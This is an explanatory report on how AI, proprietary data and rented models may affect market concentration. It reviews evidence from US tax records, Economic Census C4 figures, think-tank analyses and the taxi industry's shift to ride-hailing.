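The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) explains how data could favour established firms in finance, health care and retail. These firms can use their records of many past customer interactions to fine-tune a general AI model, which means training it further for a specific task. If the service improves and attracts more customers, the firm collects more records.

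If one insurer trains a fraud-detection model on 1 million past claims and another trains one on 10,000, the larger insurer's advantage is mostly in detecting rare kinds of fraud. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, the smaller insurer has 200 examples of fraud, which may be enough to recognise common tricks. But if a particular scheme appears in one claim out of 10,000, the smaller insurer has probably seen it about once and the larger one about 100 times. Whether this advantage wins the larger insurer customers depends on how much the rare cases cost.

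*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that dominant technology companies' advantage comes from combining data across many products and markets, rather than from any single dataset. A competitor might match a company's shopping data but not its shopping, location and search data together.

Large collections of data don't always contain what a new product needs. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up whose AI arranged meetings by email. Google had an enormous amount of email and calendar data, but the start-up's founder said none of it showed how people respond when an AI negotiates with them. The start-up had to create that data by running its service.

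### When everyone can rent the same model

Most firms rent access to AI models from a few developers rather than building their own, and their competitors can do the same. If the model cuts every firm's costs by the same fraction, market shares don't change, as in the earlier case where every firm adopts.

Rented AI can also help small firms compete. It may reduce the minimum efficient scale, which is the smallest size at which a firm can produce about as cheaply as larger competitors. The OECD paper on downstream markets cites a supplier's estimate that AI handles a customer enquiry for 25 to 50 cents, compared with $3 to $6 for a person. A small online shop that gets 20 enquiries a night couldn't justify hiring a night shift, but it could use AI to answer them for $10 at 50 cents each.

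The paper also cites an experiment with more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Access to GPT-4 improved the weaker consultants' performance by 43 percent and the strongest consultants' by 17 percent. The OECD suggests that AI could therefore help small firms compete without large teams of experts. However, all the participants worked for the same large firm, so the experiment shows that the gap narrowed between workers but doesn't test whether it would narrow between companies.

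Besides renting a model, firms may also have to pay to connect it to old computer systems, organise their data and train staff. If this work costs $200,000, that is 0.2 percent of annual sales for a firm that sells $100 million a year, but 10 percent for one that sells $2 million. Suppliers can reduce this cost by building AI into products that small firms already use, as the Chinese e-commerce platform did for its sellers.

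Widespread access to the same models could make proprietary data more valuable. When every insurer can rent a model that reads claims equally well, better records of past fraud are one of the few remaining advantages. Small firms also depend on the model developers' terms. A developer could keep its best model for selected customers or favour its own product over those of the firms that rent from it.

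AI may also change how readily customers switch between firms. The OECD paper notes that AI assistants make it easier to find and compare products, which can bring in people who would not otherwise have bought anything but also intensifies competition for existing customers. In the earlier model, an adopter with 30 percent of the market and an industry demand elasticity of 2 captures 51 percent of its extra unit sales from rivals when the elasticity of substitution between firms is 5. If easier comparison raises that elasticity to 8, the captured fraction rises to 68 percent. An assistant that steers shoppers towards certain sellers could have the opposite effect by making other sellers harder to find.

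### Evidence on computing power and data

Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, tested whether technology favours firms with a lot of data. In their model, a firm without enough AI to process its raw data becomes overloaded, and collecting more makes it worse off. Cheaper computing therefore helps data-rich firms most, because they have the most unused data. Data already in usable form can substitute for computing power and help other firms compete.

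The researchers examined data from 2000 to 2023 and focused on two events. The first was the launch of Amazon Web Services in 2006, which let firms rent computing power instead of buying their own machines. The second was the introduction in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made it much easier to process raw text.

As Firooz and colleagues summarise the results, cheaper computing raised concentration by favouring large, data-rich firms, while better processing of raw data lowered it by helping smaller ones. A retailer with only a few thousand customer emails may be an example. In 2006, it had too few to train a useful model, so cheap computing wouldn't have helped it much. A language model already trained on other text can sort those emails without learning the task from scratch.

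These results support both sides of the argument about large firms. Proprietary data can strengthen their lead when the main obstacle is computing power, but the lead can shrink when smaller firms gain access to tools that need less data. The evidence is limited because each technology became available to the whole economy at once, and later events, such as the 2008 financial crisis after the launch of Amazon Web Services, may have affected data-rich and data-poor firms differently. The data also end only a year after ChatGPT appeared, before most firms had much chance to use rented language models.

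## What market-concentration statistics show

Concentration statistics provide a baseline, though on their own they can't separate growth in the market from large firms taking share from rivals. Some go back much further than any data on AI and show that large firms were gaining share long before they used it, so a further gain today isn't necessarily due to AI.

### A century of rising shares

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses US tax statistics that sort corporations by size. The top 1 percent of corporations made about 60 percent of corporate sales in 1959 and 80 percent in 2018. Their share of corporate assets rose from 70 percent in 1931 to 97 percent in 2018. Most of the gain went to the largest 0.1 percent and came from mid-sized corporations, since the bottom half held very little share to begin with.

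Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale trade after that. Foreign trade can't explain all of the rise, because manufacturing became more concentrated before globalisation accelerated, and services are traded relatively little across borders.

Smaller corporations' share of sales fell from 40 to 20 percent, but their combined sales still grew if total sales more than doubled, which almost certainly happened because the US economy grew several times over in those six decades. The tax records can't show whether smaller corporations would have grown faster without competition from the largest ones.

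In an earlier version of the same paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) also compared industries over periods of about 20 years. They found that inflation-adjusted output grew faster in industries where concentration rose more. These industries also put more of their investment into research and information technology, which they interpret as a sign of growing economies of scale. If large firms had only taken sales from small ones, there would be no obvious reason for their industries to grow faster. But an industry can also grow at another's expense, as when restaurant chains win customers who used to buy groceries.

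Large firms' share of sales has also risen outside the United States. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann collected records from ten market economies for *Business Concentration around the World* (2026). In the countries with long sales records, the top 1 percent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent by the 2010s. The latest share is nearly 87 percent in Switzerland and about 73 percent in Germany, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026).

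The 1 percent of firms with the most employees accounted for roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century, even as sales became more concentrated. If the same firms led in both sales and jobs, their sales per worker would have risen from equal to other firms' to four times as high. The two groups overlap only in part, so the true figure is probably different. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms expanded by automating, because they are more willing to pay the upfront cost. A big company that uses AI to win customers without hiring anyone would fit this pattern. The exception is retail and wholesale trade, where employment became concentrated almost as much as sales, perhaps because shops and warehouses had fewer tasks that machines could do.

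### The superstar-firm explanation

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation for why sales became more concentrated while workers' share of income fell. In their model, the most productive firms have lower costs, charge lower prices and sell more. They also have higher markups, so wages make up a smaller share of the value they produce.

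Customers then become more sensitive to price, for example because the internet makes comparison easier. Every firm has to accept a lower markup, which raises its labour share. But customers also move to the most productive firms, where the labour share is low. This shift can outweigh the rise within firms and lower the industry's overall labour share, as in this example of an industry with one superstar.

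| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar's share of the industry | 30% | 50% |
| Labour share at the superstar | 40% | 42% |
| Labour share at other firms | 70% | 72% |
| Labour share in the whole industry | 61% | 57% |

The labour share can rise at every firm and still fall in the industry if business shifts towards firms with lower labour shares. This happens only if a few firms are far more productive than the rest. Under the Pareto distribution, which economists often assume for firms' productivity, the two effects cancel exactly, and the industry's labour share does not change.

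Autor and colleagues tested the model with Economic Census records for 676 industries between 1982 and 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales rose by about 14 percentage points in the average retail industry and about 6 points in the average manufacturing industry, with larger industries given more weight. The labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, payroll fell by 16 percentage points as a share of value added. About 13 of those points came from surviving firms with low labour shares growing relative to other survivors, and about 3 came from a fall in the average surviving firm's labour share.

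These results make it less likely that weak competition explains the whole trend. If large and small firms alike had found it easier to raise prices, the labour share should have fallen at the typical firm. Concentration also rose in Europe, where competition authorities were stricter. But when Autor and colleagues broke down the change in other ways, they found that the labour share also fell within the largest firms as their industries became more concentrated.

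In the model, superstar firms grow by capturing market share from less productive competitors, some of which close, though customers benefit from lower prices. The tests mostly concern wages and markups, so they don't show how much of the superstars' actual growth came from rivals.

In manufacturing, industries with larger increases in C4 tended to have faster growth in output per worker and in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. But the correlations are only 0.13 and 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match, so productivity growth explains little of the variation in concentration.

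This explanation is not specific to AI. Autor and colleagues note that network effects or cheaper software could produce the same pattern if the firms gaining market share have low labour shares.

### Little change in the latest US figures

The most recent official figures show almost no change in concentration in the average US industry. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?* calculates the average C4, the combined market share of an industry's four largest firms, from the last five Economic Censuses, counting every industry equally.

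| | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average C4 | 35.0% | 36.8% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 34.7% |

ITIF's *Still Insignificant* finds that the average rose slightly, from 34.3 percent in 2017 to 34.6 percent in 2022, while the median fell from 32 to 30.6 percent. The other think tank found a slight fall in the average. Both use their figures to argue against stricter antitrust policy. They used the same census tables, and their averages differ mainly because the Census Bureau redefines some industries before each count and the two think tanks handled those changes differently.

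ITIF matched 889 industries across the two years. About half became more concentrated and half less. Although the average was stable, C4 rose by more than 10 percentage points in about 8 percent of the industries and fell by at least that much in about 7 percent.

When the Census Bureau had merged two industries into one, ITIF estimated the merged industry's 2017 C4 as the average of the two old figures, weighted by sales. This estimate can be much too high. Suppose two industries each have $100 million in sales, and in each one four firms of equal size account for 60 percent of sales. If all eight firms are different companies, the top four firms in the merged industry have $60 million of the $200 million in sales, or 30 percent. ITIF's method gives 60 percent. Overestimating concentration in 2017 makes any later increase look smaller, so the true rise in merged industries may be larger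 than ITIF reports.

The bias probably runs the other way in retail. The 2017 census put most online and mail-order sellers in one huge industry with a C4 of 36.6 percent. In 2022 the Census Bureau sorted them into industries by what they sold. ITIF thinks this change makes some of the increases in retail concentration look larger than they were.

American Action Forum kept the original industry codes, which avoids these estimates but means its averages cover a changing set of industries. C4 rose by an average of 2.6 points among industries with the same code in 2002 and 2022, but the average across all industries fell by 0.3 points. The industries that kept their codes may not be typical, so neither figure shows conclusively how much concentration changed.

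### Web search portals

According to ITIF, C4 rose by more than 35 percentage points between 2017 and 2022 in the industry that covers web search portals and miscellaneous information services. This industry includes companies at the centre of AI.

Part of this rise probably comes from a change in definition. The 2017 codes grouped search portals with internet publishing and broadcasting, and the 2022 codes separated them. For example, search companies with $90 million in sales would have 45 percent of a $200 million category. Moving $100 million of publishers' sales to another category would raise the search companies' share to 90 percent, even though no company's sales had changed.

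Even a genuine increase would not show where the sales came from. A search company's new advertising revenue could come from a smaller search engine, from newspapers, or from businesses that had never advertised before. Only in the first case would the company have taken sales from a competitor in the search industry. ITIF adds that chatbots have probably begun to reduce search companies' share since 2022, a change the census could not yet record.

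### Why the long-run and recent figures differ

The tax records show a steep rise in concentration over a century, while the recent census averages show almost none. They conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things.

The largest difference is in how many firms count as large. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1 percent included about 58,000 of them. C4 covers only the four largest firms in each industry. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, and the four largest keep 30 percent of sales while the next six grow from 10 to 25 percent. C4 doesn't change, but the top 1 percent's share rises from 40 to 55 percent. Something like this happened in wholesale trade. According to Autor and colleagues, the four largest firms' share rose by about 5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, and the 20 largest firms' share rose by about 10.

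The top 1 percent also includes more firms as the number of corporations grows, which could raise its share automatically. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by tracking a fixed number of businesses, such as the largest 5,000, and found a similar trend. The economy-wide share can also rise when industries with large firms grow faster than others, even if no industry becomes more concentrated.

The think tanks' averages also give every industry equal weight, regardless of size. If C4 rises from 30 to 40 percent in an industry with $900 billion in sales and falls from 50 to 40 percent in one with $100 billion, the simple average stays at 40 percent, but the sales-weighted average rises from 32 to 40 percent. Decker and Williams gave larger industries more weight and found that C4 generally rose across sectors between 1997 and 2017.

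Five years is also a short time. The top 1 percent's share of sales rose by 20 points in 59 years, an average of about 1.7 points every five years. Revisions to industry codes could easily hide a change that small.

#### Imports

Economic Census figures describe production in the United States, so they leave out foreign competitors. If American furniture makers all lose a fifth of their sales to imports, their shares of US production stay the same and so does C4.

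ITIF adjusted for trade in 297 industries, nearly all in manufacturing, by dividing the top four firms' sales by US production plus imports minus exports. This lowered the average C4 for 2022 from 42.6 to 36.6 percent. After the adjustment, concentration fell 2 points between 2017 and 2022 instead of rising 0.4.

The adjustment is imperfect because it takes exports out of the market but not out of the top four firms' sales. If US production is $100 million, of which the top four make $50 million, and the country exports $80 million and imports $20 million, the adjusted C4 is 50/40, or 125 percent. The adjustment also can't identify a foreign company that has become one of the market's four largest sellers.

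#### National and local markets

Concentration can rise nationally while customers get more choice where they live. Suppose 100 towns each have one independent hardware shop that sells $100,000 a year. A chain then opens a branch in every town and sells $50,000 a year in each, while each independent shop's sales fall to $80,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National C4 | 4% | 40% |
| HHI within each town | 10,000 | about 5,270 |
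| Sales in each town | $100,000 | $130,000 |

If nothing else changed, $20,000 of each branch's sales came from the local shop and the other $30,000 were new. Each town went from one seller to two, and most of the chain's sales were market expansion, but the national figure would make it look as if a few firms were taking over the market.

Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, measured concentration within each industry in each US county. Between 1992 and 2017, local sales became more concentrated even though local employment became less so. The spread of national chains therefore did not prevent local sales concentration from rising.

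### What the statistics can't detect

Compustat and census data also differ on how concentration changes over time. Decker and Williams found that the correlation between the two sources' five-year changes is about 0.2 or less.

One reason is that Compustat has very few companies in most narrow industries. In 2017 it had four or fewer in about 70 percent of them, so C4 in those industries was automatically 100 percent. In about a fifth of industries, the listed companies' recorded sales were larger than those of the entire US industry, probably because Compustat can include foreign sales and puts each company in a single industry. Decker and Williams replaced Compustat's industry totals with official ones, but the correlation for C4 in 2017 was still only 0.27. The regressions that link AI investment to concentration among listed companies may therefore be weak evidence about concentration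 in the wider industry.

Concentration statistics can be accurate and still not show intense competition. Suppose four firms each have 15 percent of a market and two others each have 5 percent. If the two smaller firms use AI to swap market shares with two of the leaders, C4 stays at 60 percent and the HHI doesn't change, even though a fifth of the market's sales have moved from one firm to another.

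Autor and colleagues measured how often the largest companies change, though across industries rather than within them. Of the 500 largest listed US companies by worldwide sales in 2000, 66 percent had also been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015 that share had risen to 82 percent. Large companies had become harder to displace well before generative AI appeared, so stable leadership today would not be evidence that AI protects incumbents.

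The official statistics also arrive slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau released the 2022 concentration tables in April 2025. With the same delay, the first tables to reflect widespread business use of generative AI would appear in 2030.

### Concentration in shrinking and growing markets

Concentration can rise in a growing market or a shrinking one. In *Industrial Concentration in the United States*, Kulick (2022) compared industries between 2002 and 2017 and found that output and employment tended to grow faster where the four largest firms' combined market share (C4) increased. The link was strongest in the fastest-growing industries.

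Luggage and leather goods shops may be an exception. Their C4 rose from 49.8 to 81.5 percent over the same period. Kulick attributes such increases in specialised retail to competition from general stores and online sellers. If the industry's sales had fallen from $1 billion to $600 million, for example, the four largest chains' sales would have fallen from $498 million to $489 million, and the other shops' sales from $502 million to $111 million. The chains' share would have risen by more than 30 points even though their sales fell slightly, and the other shops would have lost customers mainly to sellers outside the industry.

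#### How ride-hailing changed the taxi industry

The US taxi industry is a clearer case of share and market size rising together. Kulick gives its C4 and total revenue for four census years, which is enough to calculate the revenue of the four largest firms and of all the others.

| | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 11.8% | 77.2% |
| Industry revenue | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
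| Four largest firms | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Other firms | $1.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

Kulick links the jump after 2012 to the arrival of ride-hailing platforms, which let passengers order a car through an app. The four largest firms' revenue grew by $7.8 billion in five years, while other firms' revenue rose by about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation. Almost all of the leaders' growth was new revenue for the industry, even though C4 alone would make the industry look close to a monopoly.

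But the other firms might have grown faster without the platforms. Their revenue had increased by about 37 percent in the previous five years. At that pace, it would have reached $3.0 billion in 2017, about $0.6 billion more than it did. On this rough assumption, about 8 percent of the leaders' added revenue came at the expense of other firms in the census.

The "other firms" are also not the same companies in both years. If the four leaders of 2017 were all newcomers, the previous leaders would have dropped into the other group. The companies that made the whole industry's $2.5 billion in 2012 would have made at most $2.4 billion in 2017, a small decline instead of a small gain.

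A more serious problem is that the Economic Census covers only businesses with employees, as Autor and colleagues point out. It leaves out self-employed drivers who own or rent their cabs, and they are common in this industry. Suppose these drivers took in $5 billion in fares in 2012 and only $3 billion in 2017. With their fares added to the table, the total for everyone outside the top four would have fallen from $7.2 billion to $5.4 billion. That $1.8 billion loss would equal almost a quarter of the leaders' gain, but the census figures alone wouldn't show it.

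The platforms' own drivers are mostly self-employed as well. The estimate of total spending on rides therefore depends on whether the platforms reported full fares or only the part they kept, which isn't clear from Kulick's figures. If they reported only their part, passengers' spending grew by more than the table shows.

The rise in C4 is also measured nationally. Kulick argues that it reflects the end of local taxi monopolies. In a city where one cab company had most of the business, two new apps would have given passengers more choice, even as the same two apps came to dominate the country. Some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or driven, so if the market were defined as all urban transport, part of the apparent expansion would count as capture.
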